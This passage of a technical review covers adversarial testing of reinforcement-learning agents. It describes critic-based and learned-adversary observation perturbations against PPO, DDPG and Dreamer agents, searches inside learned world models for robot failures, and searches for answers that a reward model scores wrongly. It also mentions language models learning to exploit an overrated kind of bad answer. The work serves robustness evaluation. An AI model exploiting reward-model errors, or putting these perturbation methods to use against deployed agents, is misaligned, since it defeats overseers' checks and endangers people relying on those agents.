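Zhang and colleagues proposed two searches that don't use the agent's critic. For Robust Sarsa, the tester runs the finished agent, records its states, actions and rewards, and trains a new Q on them. The agent no longer changes, so the new critic has a steadier target than the original one had. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = Σ [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a)]²

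The first sum is the usual temporal-difference error. In the second, â ranges over actions close to a, for instance within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the maximum is the largest difference between the value of any such action and that of a. Penalising this difference smooths the critic, which suppresses the small, steep errors that distort its gradients. The weight λ controls the strength of the smoothing. The tester then runs the search described above with the new Q.

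Robust Sarsa still needs the policy's gradient. But its critic learns from rewards the agent actually collected, so the attack is an independent adversary by this report's definition.

The maximal action difference search does without a critic altogether and looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. When the agent draws its actions from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, the search maximises

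(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

The gradient of this quantity is zero at ŝ = s, where the difference is smallest, so the search adds random noise to move away from the starting point.

The idea has some mathematical support. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest fall in value under the worst adversary is at most α times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, where

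α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × the largest possible reward

An agent whose actions hardly change is therefore safe, but the guarantee is very loose. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while the return can't exceed 100 times that reward. If rewards are never negative, the limit is informative only when the action probabilities change by less than about 0.5 per cent. A large change in action may also do no harm, since an agent may have several good ways to walk.

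### Results for PPO agents

Zhang and colleagues tested these searches on simulated bodies that earn reward mainly for moving forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a humanoid. Each figure below is the average return, over 50 episodes, of an agent trained with standard PPO, so a lower figure means a more effective search.

| Body | No perturbation | Random noise | Lowest V(ŝ), agent's critic | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
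|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 1505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 4469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 1140 | 1036 |

On Walker2d, perturbations found with the agent's own critic reduced the return less than random noise did. A tester who stopped there would have reported that sensor errors of this size reduced the agent's return by less than 1 per cent, but Robust Sarsa found errors of the same size that cut it by 80 per cent. Maximal action difference, which doesn't use the critic, also missed these errors, so dropping the critic was not enough to find them. On the humanoid, the return rose slightly under both noise and the critic-based search, probably by chance, because the unperturbed agent's results varied widely between episodes.

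### A wrong objective or a poor critic?

We can't judge from these figures how good the PPO critics were, because the search minimised V(ŝ), which is the wrong objective however accurate V is. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason the search was weak.

Their tests of another training method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), are fairer because DDPG learns a Q-function. The search can therefore use the correct objective, and any remaining weakness comes from the critic or its gradients. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target and returns are negative. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole and the unperturbed agent scores 1000.

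| Task | No perturbation | Agent's own Q | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1487 | 187 | 180 | 336 |
| Hopper | 3302 | 2504 | 2745 | 606 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 92 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −24.4 | −27.7 | −21.7 |
| Walker2d | 1870 | 1301 | 1564 | 959 |

Attacks using the agent's own critic did more damage than Robust Sarsa on Ant, a four-legged body, and on Reacher, without requiring the tester to train a new critic. They achieved only a small part of the possible damage on Hopper and none of it on the pendulum. The tester could not have determined from the critic's output which of these cases applied.

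The pendulum result looks like a problem with gradients. The agent still scored 1000 when Zhang and colleagues trained a new Q without smoothing, but only 92 when they included it. Fresh data and the right objective weren't enough without a usable gradient. Smoothing also helped on Ant and Hopper, but it made little difference on Walker2d and slightly weakened the search on Reacher.

For the PPO agent on Walker2d, the same comparison roughly separates the two causes. Switching from the agent's V to a new, unsmoothed Q lowered the return from 4589 to 2225, and smoothing lowered it further to 914. Most of the drop therefore came with the change of objective, though that step also replaced the critic. The humanoid was an exception, since the unsmoothed Q lowered the return further there (to 716) than the smoothed one did (to 1036).

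Agents that choose actions directly by Q-value avoid the problem of a separate critic. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes whichever action has the highest Q-value, so its value estimates determine its policy. Zhang and colleagues searched for changes to Atari screens that would make such an agent abandon its preferred action, altering each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. In Pong the score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, and in Freeway it fell from 34 to 0. The gradient of these Q-values measures how changes to the observation affect the agent's choice of action, so it stays useful even if the values are inaccurate.

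### An adversary that learns from the results

All these searches consider one step at a time. Q^π(s,a) measures the expected return if the agent sees correctly from the next step on. This holds for the agent's own Q and for the one in Robust Sarsa, which is trained on unperturbed episodes. But the adversary will alter the next observation too. Suppose one false reading makes a car brake needlessly, which lowers Q by 0.3, and another makes it drift towards a cliff edge, which lowers Q by 0.1. The one-step search selects the first reading, but an adversary that plans ahead would choose the second, because one more false reading could then send the car over the edge.

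*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains an adversary that can plan in this way. The adversary observes the true state s and outputs a change Δ, which a program clips so that s + Δ stays within the permitted set. The agent acts on this altered state. Whenever the agent receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. While the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent and the simulator together behave like an ordinary environment for the adversary, so any standard reinforcement learning method can train it. The paper uses PPO. A perfect learner would find the most harmful sequence of errors without access to the agent's networks.

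They compared the searches on agents trained with standard PPO and on agents trained under Pattanaik and colleagues' critic-based perturbations. The limit ε was 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

| Body and training | No perturbation | Agent's critic | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard | 3167 | 1464 | 794 | 636 |
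| Hopper, against critic | 2755 | 2681 | 1219 | 291 |
| Walker2d, standard | 4472 | 3424 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Walker2d, against critic | 4058 | 4058 | 1713 | 733 |
| Ant, standard | 5687 | 4934 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, against critic | 3469 | 3469 | 1289 | −672 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7117 | 5761 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, against critic | 5241 | 5440 | 1602 | 447 |

The negative returns occurred because the learned adversary made the standard Ant and HalfCheetah agents run the wrong way, whereas Robust Sarsa made them stop moving, which leaves a small positive return. The critic-based search reduced the standard Walker2d agent's return from 4472 to 3424, but the 2020 agent's only from 4620 to 4589. The search's near-total failure on the 2020 agent therefore wasn't typical, even for the same body and training method.

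The results for agents trained against the critic show that testing with the same search used in training can mislead. On Hopper, the critic-based search now reduced the agent's return by less than 3 per cent, so a tester using only that search would conclude that the training had worked. The learned adversary reduced the same agent's return to 291, less than half of what the standard agent kept. On HalfCheetah, the training raised the lowest return from −660 to 447, but the critic-based search still made the agent look far more robust than it was. The Walker2d and Ant figures for this search exactly match the unperturbed ones, including the spread between episodes. That could be a copying error, so the Hopper and HalfCheetah figures are safer evidence.

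The comparison gave some searches more effort than others. The critic-based search used the critic that came with the agent. For Robust Sarsa, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics per agent with different settings, and for the learned adversary they trained between 100 and 200 adversaries per agent. In both cases they reported the most damaging result. Picking the lowest of many noisy averages exaggerates the damage a little. On Ant, though, the spread between episodes implies that picking the luckiest of 200 equally good adversaries would lower the average by only about 170, while the gap between Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary is 1,140. The learned adversary's advantage is therefore real, but it requires a hundred or more training runs per agent.

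Learning an adversary can also fall short of the theoretical optimum. In the full comparison of seven training methods on four bodies, Robust Sarsa did more damage than the learned adversary in 5 of the 28 cases, three on Walker2d and two on HalfCheetah. Four of those five agents had been trained against a learned adversary using ATLA, which alternates between updating the agent and updating its adversary. This training may have made them better at resisting that kind of adversary, although most of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. Since either search can do more damage, it makes sense to run both and keep the lower result.

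ATLA made agents more robust. Its strongest version gave the agent a memory of earlier observations and penalised it for changing its actions when an observation changed slightly. The lowest return under any of the searches rose from −872 to 3765 on Ant and from −660 to 4806 on HalfCheetah. Without perturbations, the return fell somewhat, to 5359 on Ant and 6157 on HalfCheetah.

### Failures that exact values do not show

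Even an accurate critic would not solve these problems, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a small gridworld. An agent walks from a start cell to a target, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and must avoid traps that each give a reward of -1. A standard algorithm, with no neural networks, computes the exact value of every cell and the best move from it, and the agent reaches the target easily.

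The adversary may then tell the agent that it is in a neighbouring cell. With the right sequence of these false reports, the agent walks into a trap repeatedly and never reaches the target, so its losses grow without limit. Every value in the table was correct, but only for an agent that knows where it is, so sorting the cells by value would not reveal the problem.

A still smaller example in the 2020 paper shows the size of the gap. It has three states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always acts correctly has an exact value of 100 in every state. One wrong action followed by correct ones is worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so according to an exact Q, a mistake lowers the return by 1 per cent. But an adversary that can swap the states can cause a mistake at every step, which reduces the return to zero. The corrected search would pick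 the harmful observations here, because 99 is less than 100, but it couldn't show the tester how serious they are before anyone runs the agent.

These failures are at least partly avoidable, even when an agent's observations are false. In the three-state example, an agent that acts at random ignores its observations and still collects 50 under the worst adversary, so the original agent's regret there is at least 50. In the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues ran a solver designed for problems with hidden information, which produced a policy with eight internal memory states. This policy earned close to the full reward against the same adversary. It received the same false reports as the first agent, but it could use earlier ones to work out where it probably was.

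### Agents with world models

Most of these tests used agents that react to a short list of measurements. More recent work applies the same searches to Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model from camera images. A Dreamer agent combines each image with its memory of earlier ones in an internal state, which both the policy and the critic take as input. The agent learns to act largely from sequences that the world model generates.

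Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four Dreamer-type agents on ten robot-arm tasks and ten other control tasks. They tried five objectives for altering the image:

- lowering V(ŝ), the critic's estimate for the altered image
- changing the distribution of actions, as in maximal action difference
- making the agent's choice of action more random
- moving the internal state away from its normal value
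- increasing the mismatch between the internal state and the world model's prediction of it

They ran each objective with one gradient step and with ten, over 20 runs, and averaged the agent's performance across a range of perturbation sizes. Lowering V(ŝ) reduced performance the most in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Making the action more random had the largest effect in 28, changing the action distribution in 12, and the other two objectives in 4 each.

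This objective had little effect against PPO on Walker2d, so its success here needs explaining. The paper suggests that a false low estimate leads the agent to avoid useful actions. But a trained Dreamer agent's policy doesn't use the critic when choosing actions, so the attack must work some other way, most likely through the internal state that the policy and critic share. In the 2020 tests, the PPO policy and critic were separate networks, so an error that lowered V could leave the action unchanged. In Dreamer, an image change that pushes the internal state towards one to which the critic assigns a low value will usually change the action too. The altered state also carries over into later steps through the agent's memory.

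The results on timing fit this account. On four of the tasks, the R2-Dreamer agent scored an average of 0.44 out of a maximum of 1 when the search for a low V(ŝ) altered every image. It scored 0.68 when the search altered only the first half of the episode and 0.74 when it altered only the second half, so early errors did more lasting harm. With every fourth image altered, the score was 0.89, not far below the 0.95 under random noise at the same rate.

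The critic looks better by its count of wins than by the scores. Across the ten control tasks, R2-Dreamer tied, scoring 0.350 when the search lowered V(ŝ) and 0.351 when it changed the action distribution. On the robot-arm tasks, making the action more random did more damage, reducing the score to 0.468, compared with 0.497 for lowering V(ŝ). *ARB4WM* also didn't include Robust Sarsa or a learned adversary, the two searches that had earlier exposed the weakness of critic-based perturbations.

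A tester who can't read an agent's critic could train a similar agent and use its critic to search for perturbations. In a simple reaching task, perturbations computed on one Dreamer-type agent often worked on the others, and those that lowered value or made actions more random transferred best. However, how well they transferred depended heavily on which agent they were computed on.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked the agent DreamerV3 in *CIVA*, which includes a comparison with a learned adversary. Their method first runs the plain search for a low V(ŝ) on 600 images and records the change it makes to each. Each change is a list of 12,288 numbers, one for each colour value in a 64 by 64 image. A standard matrix decomposition then extracts the 32 patterns that best account for all 600 changes. During the test, the search adjusts only the strengths of these patterns and smooths them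 from one image to the next.

They tested it on a walking body, Pong, and Crafter, a survival game in which the agent earns points for achievements. From step 200 onwards, every method could change each colour value by up to 24/255 of its range.

| Method | Walking | Pong | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 952 | 21 | 10.1 |
| CIVA | 704 | 3 | 7.1 |
| One fixed pattern on every image | 731 | 18 | 7.1 |
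| Learned adversary | 787 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Maximal action difference | 935 | 7 | 8.1 |

CIVA did the most damage on two tasks and tied on the third. The plain critic-based search was much weaker. On the walking task it left the agent with a score of 832, doing less damage than either the learned adversary or a single fixed pattern. Using 32 random patterns left the agent with 887, so restricting the search wasn't enough by itself either. The critic's gradient seems to mix a useful signal with detail peculiar to each image, and keeping only the patterns that recur across many images separates the two. CIVA's remedy for this problem with gradients differs from Robust Sarsa's and needs no new critic.

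The signal also depends on the critic estimating future rewards. When Wang and colleagues replaced the value estimate with the world model's prediction of the immediate reward, the perturbations lowered the walking agent's score only from 952 to 906.

The evidence for the ranking is thin. Each figure averages five episodes, and the tables give no spread. Every Pong average is a whole number, which would be unlikely if the five scores had differed, so the averages may amount to little more than one game per method. The learned adversary's weaker results on images may also reflect too little training as much as any advantage of the critic. It had to control 12,288 colour values, compared with 111 measurements for the Ant adversary, and the strong results on Ant came from the best of 100 or more adversaries. It also had to find harmful changes by trial and error, while a gradient search gets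 a direction for every pixel at once.

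## Looking for failures inside a learned world model

The attacks on Dreamer agents altered what an agent saw while it ran in its usual environment. A tester can also run the agent inside a world model, which generates the images the agent would see after each action. Nothing breaks when a robot fails there, and the tester can add a person's hand or a hot stove to the scene by editing a picture. But a failure found this way might not happen in reality if the model's predictions are wrong, and current models often predict failures badly.

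### Running the policy on predicted images

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. The tester gives the policy a photograph of the scene and an instruction. The policy chooses a short series of actions, the world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy chooses its next actions from the last of those images:

aₜ = π(ôₜ)

ôₜ₊₁ = M(ôₜ, aₜ)

Here M is the world model, ôₜ is the generated image at step t, and ô₀ is the real photograph. At the end, a person or a program checks whether the video shows the mug on the shelf.

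The tester runs the policy several times in a scene inside the world model to estimate its success rate, then changes one thing, such as the mug's position, and measures the rate again. If the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time with the mug 10 centimetres from the table's edge and 30 per cent of the time at 12 centimetres, the tester knows which positions to try with the real robot.

Searching a learned world model for failures doesn't require a value estimate. At bend C, where the critic's estimate is 0.95 but the car crashes nine times in ten, a world model with the right physics would show the crash. A tester who stopped the simulation just before the bend and scored the last state with the critic would still miss the crash.

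Errors can build up in the loop. If the model draws the mug slightly too far left, the policy reaches to the left, and the rest of the run may look nothing like what the robot would really do. Generating video is also slow. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) reports that current driving and robot models take several minutes per prediction, far longer than a critic takes to score a state. The main saving is therefore in comparison with physical trials.

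### The agent's own world model and a separate one

If a Dreamer agent's world model wrongly predicts good grip on wet bends, the policy trained inside that model learns to take them fast. Searching the same model for failures won't reveal this weakness, because the same error makes the model predict that the car gets round safely.

Some robot agents use one network to produce both actions and predicted video. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes such an agent and reviews 20 of its failures in each of two settings. In familiar scenes, the predicted video matched what happened, including the failure, in 19 of the 20 cases. A tester could have found those 19 failures by watching the predictions.

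In scenes with a changed appearance, 13 of the 20 failures came from perception errors. Sometimes the predicted video differed from what happened. In other cases the agent grasped the wrong object and correctly predicted that it would. A person watching the predicted video could spot that mistake, but a score from the same network might not reflect it, since the network could confuse the two objects in the same way when scoring.

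A separately trained world model has its own weights, so it won't necessarily misinterpret a scene in the same way as the policy. But the two can still have the same gaps in their training data. If both were trained on demonstrations in which nobody dropped a mug, the policy may be unable to recover from a slipping grip, and the world model may not predict that the mug would fall. The world model also makes errors of its own, which can make a good policy appear to fail.

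### Asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, searched a world model for behaviour that people should judge. They wanted to correct a reward model before any agent acted on it. Their reward model was a group of classifiers that labelled each moment good, unsafe or neutral. The search looked for a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, that maximised

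J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how useful it would be to label the trajectory, and p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the world model. A larger λ keeps the trajectory realistic. A user labels the result, the classifiers train on the new labels, and the search starts again. The experiments tested four versions of J on a navigation task with a goal and a trap, and on a car racing game.

| The search looks for | What it exposes | Navigation task | Car racing |
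|---|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Bad or pointless behaviour that the reward model rates as good | Empty space beyond the goal at first, then the goal itself | Driving along the road |
| Low predicted reward | Dangerous states, and harmless ones that the model rates as dangerous | The trap | Leaving the road as fast as possible |
| Disagreement among the classifiers | Borderline cases | The edges of the goal and trap | Driving to the edge of the road and slowing down |
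| Distance from labelled examples | Behaviour that nobody has judged, whatever its predicted reward | The corners of the map | Standing still |

The reward model overestimated the reward in the empty space beyond the goal, an error like the one at C. The first demonstrations ended at a goal up and to the right, so the model had learned to predict even higher rewards further in that direction. Looking for high rewards exposed the error, which looking for low rewards would have missed, and the user's labels corrected it.

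After this training, the navigation agent never entered the trap, while agents whose reward models had learned only from real trajectories failed 75 per cent of the time. The task favoured the method, though. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of motion by hand and set λ to zero, so the search could place the agent anywhere, including in the trap. Real trajectories in training started far from the trap and rarely reached it. When the final test started from the same place as training, the method did no better than the alternatives.

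In car racing, which used a learned world model, the search worked best when every trajectory followed the model's predictions exactly. Removing the search for low rewards did the most harm, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data. In all the tests, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the user.

All four searches rely on the world model to show the consequences of an action. If it wrongly shows the car getting safely round bend C, a person will label the behaviour good, and the reward model will learn the mistake.

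### Gemini robots in a video model

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran the loop with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator. They trained it further on robot recordings to predict the views from a robot's four cameras for a given series of arm positions. They used it to test eight versions of a policy that controls a two-armed robot from images and written instructions.

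Their first test had 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks. They moved objects, changed the clutter and backdrop, and reworded, misspelt or translated the instructions. People judged each eight-second video a success or a failure, and the team ran the same combinations on real robots. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but success rates in its videos were lower than on the real robots.

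They then used an image editor to add things the policies had not seen in training: a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small or large soft toy, or a new object to pick up. They rebuilt these scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though this is weak evidence because there were so few conditions. The videos also suggested why the new object caused failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a familiar banana instead.

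The team also searched for dangerous behaviour. They generated scenes containing a hazard and used a language model to keep only those where the danger depended on both the picture and the request. The simulated robot touched a person's hand next to a red block when told "Quick, grab the red block!" It also closed a laptop when asked, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. Both happened again when the team set up the scenes with real props.

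These cases show that the search can find real dangers, but we can't tell from them how many of its warnings are false, because the paper gives no count of the scenes searched or of the predicted dangers that the real robot avoided. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The project involved more than 1,600 real trials, so its predictions were checked far more than most testers could manage.

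### WorldFailBench

A world model that predicts a robot's success rate correctly may still get wrong how the robot fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared how policies fail in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a trusted simulator or the real robot. They trained each world model further on expert demonstrations from the environment it had to imitate.

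The reference runs included 5,000 from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, using five policies on 20 tasks. Another 1,500 came from LIBERO, a simulator of a one-armed robot, and 400 from a real G1 humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and put clothes in a basket. Six of the seven models were available for LIBERO and the G1. In the two simulators, the team also repeated the reference runs to see how much results vary by chance.

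The failure-reason test separates planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from execution failures, such as missing a grasp. Two experts labelled each failed run. For each policy, the error is the average gap between the real and predicted frequencies of the two types. Suppose 10 per cent of a policy's real runs are planning failures and 30 per cent are execution failures, but the world model predicts the reverse. The error is 20 percentage points, even though the success rate is 60 per cent in both cases.

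On RoboTwin, the seven models' average errors ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave an error of 6.1 points, so chance explains only a small part of the models' errors.

The failure-stage test divides each task into steps such as reaching, grasping and placing, and records the step where the run first went decisively wrong. The stage error sums the differences in failure frequency across all steps, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The correlations below measure whether a model preserves the differences between policies, first in success rate and then in how often they fail at each step.

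| World model | Success-rate correlation | Failure-type error (points) | Stage error | Stage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, repeated | 0.942 | 6.1 | 0.094 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 | 0.655 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 | 0.721 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 | 0.633 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 | 0.783 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 | 0.751 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 | 0.817 | −0.046 |
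| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 | 0.667 | −0.123 |

None of the models had a useful stage correlation. On a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16 per cent. DreamDojo predicted 6 per cent for grasping and 46 per cent for placing. An engineer who relied on these predictions would work on placing, even though the policy failed much more often at grasping.

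The failure-boundary test is closest to what a tester does when varying a scene. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighbouring conditions whose success rates in the simulator differed by at least 30 points. They fixed a list of 60 such pairs, remeasured their success rates in the simulator with new random seeds, and then ran each world model on the same pairs.

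The best model for each kind of change got the direction right in only 69 per cent of cases for position, 59 per cent for orientation and 76 per cent for size. In one task, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a policy's real success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

Across all seven models and 60 pairs, 95.2 per cent of the responses understated the size of the change. Part of this comes from how the team chose the pairs, because no model can overstate a real fall from 100 per cent to zero. The size of the errors is stronger evidence. The average error in the predicted change was between 46 and 72 points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 2 points or less when the team repeated the simulator runs.

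All these pairs are places where the simulator showed a change, whereas a tester who searches inside a world model starts from a change in the model and then checks it in reality. The benchmark therefore measures how many real boundaries such a search would miss, but not how many of the boundaries it found would be false.

Results on LIBERO give some evidence of false failures. In a task of putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, the three policies failed to grasp the soup in 18 to 36 per cent of simulator runs, but in 98 to 100 per cent of DreamDojo's runs. In another task, turning a book from 40 to 50 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, but three world models predicted zero success at both angles. A tester using those models could not tell where the policy begins to fail.

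Results on the real G1 were better, with average failure-type errors of 9 to 24 points, but a model that did well on one task often did badly on the other. A2World had the highest stage correlation for sweeping, 0.47, but only 0.05 for collecting clothes. Each correlation is based on just four policies.

### Why a good ranking can hide misplaced failures

A world model can rank policies correctly as long as it puts their overall success rates in the right order, but many different patterns of failure can produce the same rate. In this made-up example, the world model gets both success rates exactly right.

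| Policy | Real grasping failures | Real placing failures | Predicted grasping failures | Predicted placing failures | Success rate, real and predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Q | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The model correctly ranks P above Q. But it suggests that P needs practice at placing, which P never gets wrong, and that Q mainly needs practice at grasping.

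A learned world model can easily rank policies correctly while showing their failures in the wrong places, because a clumsy policy tends to do worse in any roughly realistic environment. If the model draws small objects badly, all the policies may fail at grasping, and the clumsiest will fail most often. The ranking then reflects a real difference in skill, even though the policies fail at grasping because of the model's flaw.

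False failures early in a task also hide real failures later on. In DreamDojo's version of the soup task, the robot almost never picks up the soup, so a tester can't learn whether it would drop the tomato sauce afterwards.

### Predicting success after bad actions

Robots learn mostly from successful demonstrations. A world model trained on the same recordings may learn that a mug rises whenever a gripper closes near it, even if the grip is too weak. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias. The researchers altered successful action sequences in six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, shaking on contact, a tilted wrist, or overshooting the object. They then checked whether the generated video still showed success.

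The tests covered 12 model configurations. The smaller version of DreamDojo showed a failure for 48.7 per cent of the altered sequences. After more training on successful demonstrations from one robot, that fell to 23.1 per cent, while the share of normal tasks it showed as completed rose from 14 to 92 per cent. A version seven times larger showed a failure for only 12.8 per cent of the altered sequences, both before and after this training.

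The fall from 48.7 per cent may exaggerate the harm done by the extra training. Before that training, the smaller model rarely predicted success even after good actions, so some of its correct predictions of failure were probably accidental. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered actions would fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran actions with the same kinds of alterations in LIBERO. In one group of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. That share depends on the robot and the size of the alterations, but it shows that predicting success after a clumsy action is sometimes correct.

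The other 484 sequences really failed, which makes them a better test. Xu and colleagues used them on Cosmos Policy, a model that produces actions, predicted images and value estimates, so the estimates here are the agent's own. It gave 79 per cent of the failed sequences a value above 0.5. A randomly chosen success had a higher value than a randomly chosen failure only about half the time, no better than chance. Yet the model completed about 98 per cent of these tasks when it chose its own actions. A search guided by its values would have had almost no useful information for comparing altered actions.

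They then trained the model further on other altered sequences, both successful and failed, with their true outcomes. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30 per cent, and a success now outscored a failure 74 per cent of the time. However, the share of successes given low values rose from 31 to 38 per cent. In three more training runs, the share of overrated failures was as high as 43 per cent. Training on altered demonstrations helped the model separate success from failure much more than training on the same number of new failures by the policy, probably because each altered sequence shows what a different action does in the same scene.

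Low values alone would have been misleading. On a group of longer tasks, the original model gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also gave low values to more than 99 per cent of successes.

*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias in video predictions for a two-armed robot. The baseline model often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, especially where real success rates were low. Training on alternative actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

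These results seem to conflict with the Veo study and the LIBERO results for DreamDojo, where predicted success was too low. But *MiraBench* and *DreamTrue* fixed the actions in advance, so the model only had to show their result. In closed-loop tests, the policy responds to the generated images, and a distorted object may lead it to miss. The same model can therefore show a bad grasp succeeding and also cause a good policy to fail.

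### Failures that do not exist

False failures are more common among a search's results than among all the scenes, because the search keeps the cases that look worst. Suppose a policy really fails in 20 of 10,000 scenes. The world model shows 10 of those failures, and it also wrongly shows a failure in 1 per cent of the scenes where the policy succeeds, or about 100. A search that finds every apparent failure returns about 110 scenes, and the policy really fails in only 10 of them.

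With a graded score, the search favours scenes where the model's error makes the outcome look worse, and it can find larger errors by trying more scenes. A gradient search can even construct images unlike anything in the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

Such errors are easier to find when a score guides the search. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched directly for starting conditions where a world model's predictions differed most from the simulator's. The task was to push a T-shaped block, with 12,016 possible starting conditions and 64 tries per search. Random choice found an error above a set size in 10.9 per cent of searches, a standard search method in 40.6 per cent, and their own method in 54.7 per cent.

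The errors usually persisted with new random seeds and after small changes to the starting condition. Rerunning a suspected failure in the same world model is therefore a poor check, because a false one may well reappear. The tester has to try it in the reference environment.

Seo and colleagues tried to keep such a search realistic. Their world models generate video from random noise, so the same actions can lead to different futures. Instead of sampling many futures, they adjusted the noise to make a chosen failure appear. A second model watched the video and answered a question such as whether the coffee beans had spilled. The search maximised

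log p(yes) − log p(no) + plausibility

The plausibility term penalises noise that no longer looks like the random noise used in training. On 100 action sequences that had really failed, the search found a failure in 94 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for random sampling with the same computing budget. The test included no successful sequences, so it couldn't reveal false alarms.

One experiment measured false alarms on a simple simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random. The car's exact rules of motion were known, so it was possible to work out which trajectories could enter a forbidden area. Without the plausibility term, the search showed many safe trajectories entering that area. With the term, it found most of the real dangers and raised few false alarms.

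But the term can only keep the search close to what the world model has learned. A driving model that wasn't trained on collisions couldn't produce them even when the search was aimed at them, so a tester could conclude that a dangerous car was safe. More real data can fill such gaps. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) used a world model's own errors to decide what data to collect, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.

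## Using a reward model to find answers it scores wrongly

Developers often train language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, the language model may learn to write answers of that kind. A tester can look for such mistakes by generating new answers guided by the reward model's scores. A crash in a simulator is easy to recognise, but someone has to decide whether an answer is good, and the tester can't rely on the reward model for this because its scores are what they are testing.

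### Learning from pairs of answers

To train a reward model, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The model r takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. Training adjusts the model to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

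Adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A score of −3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a tester has to look for pairs of answers in the wrong order. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from a pair in the dataset and generate a new answer that should be as good as y₊ or as bad as y₋. The reward model fails if

r(x,y′₊) < r(x,y₋)  or  r(x,y₊) < r(x,y′₋)

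where y′₊ is the new good answer and y′₋ the new bad one. One of their examples starts with a request for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer suggests glitter and scores 3.23. The rejected answer suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, and scores 0.73. The search produced a polite refusal that scored −3.56.

### Choosing tokens that lower the score

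The REFORM method writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses a policy, here a language model, that has learned to write answers like the preferred ones. At each step the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the partial answer with each one added, and the search favours tokens that give a low score. Because every token comes from the policy's shortlist, the answer should stay good while its score falls.

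In simplified form, the search picks the token t that maximises

−r(x, [y,t]) + α log π(t | x,y)

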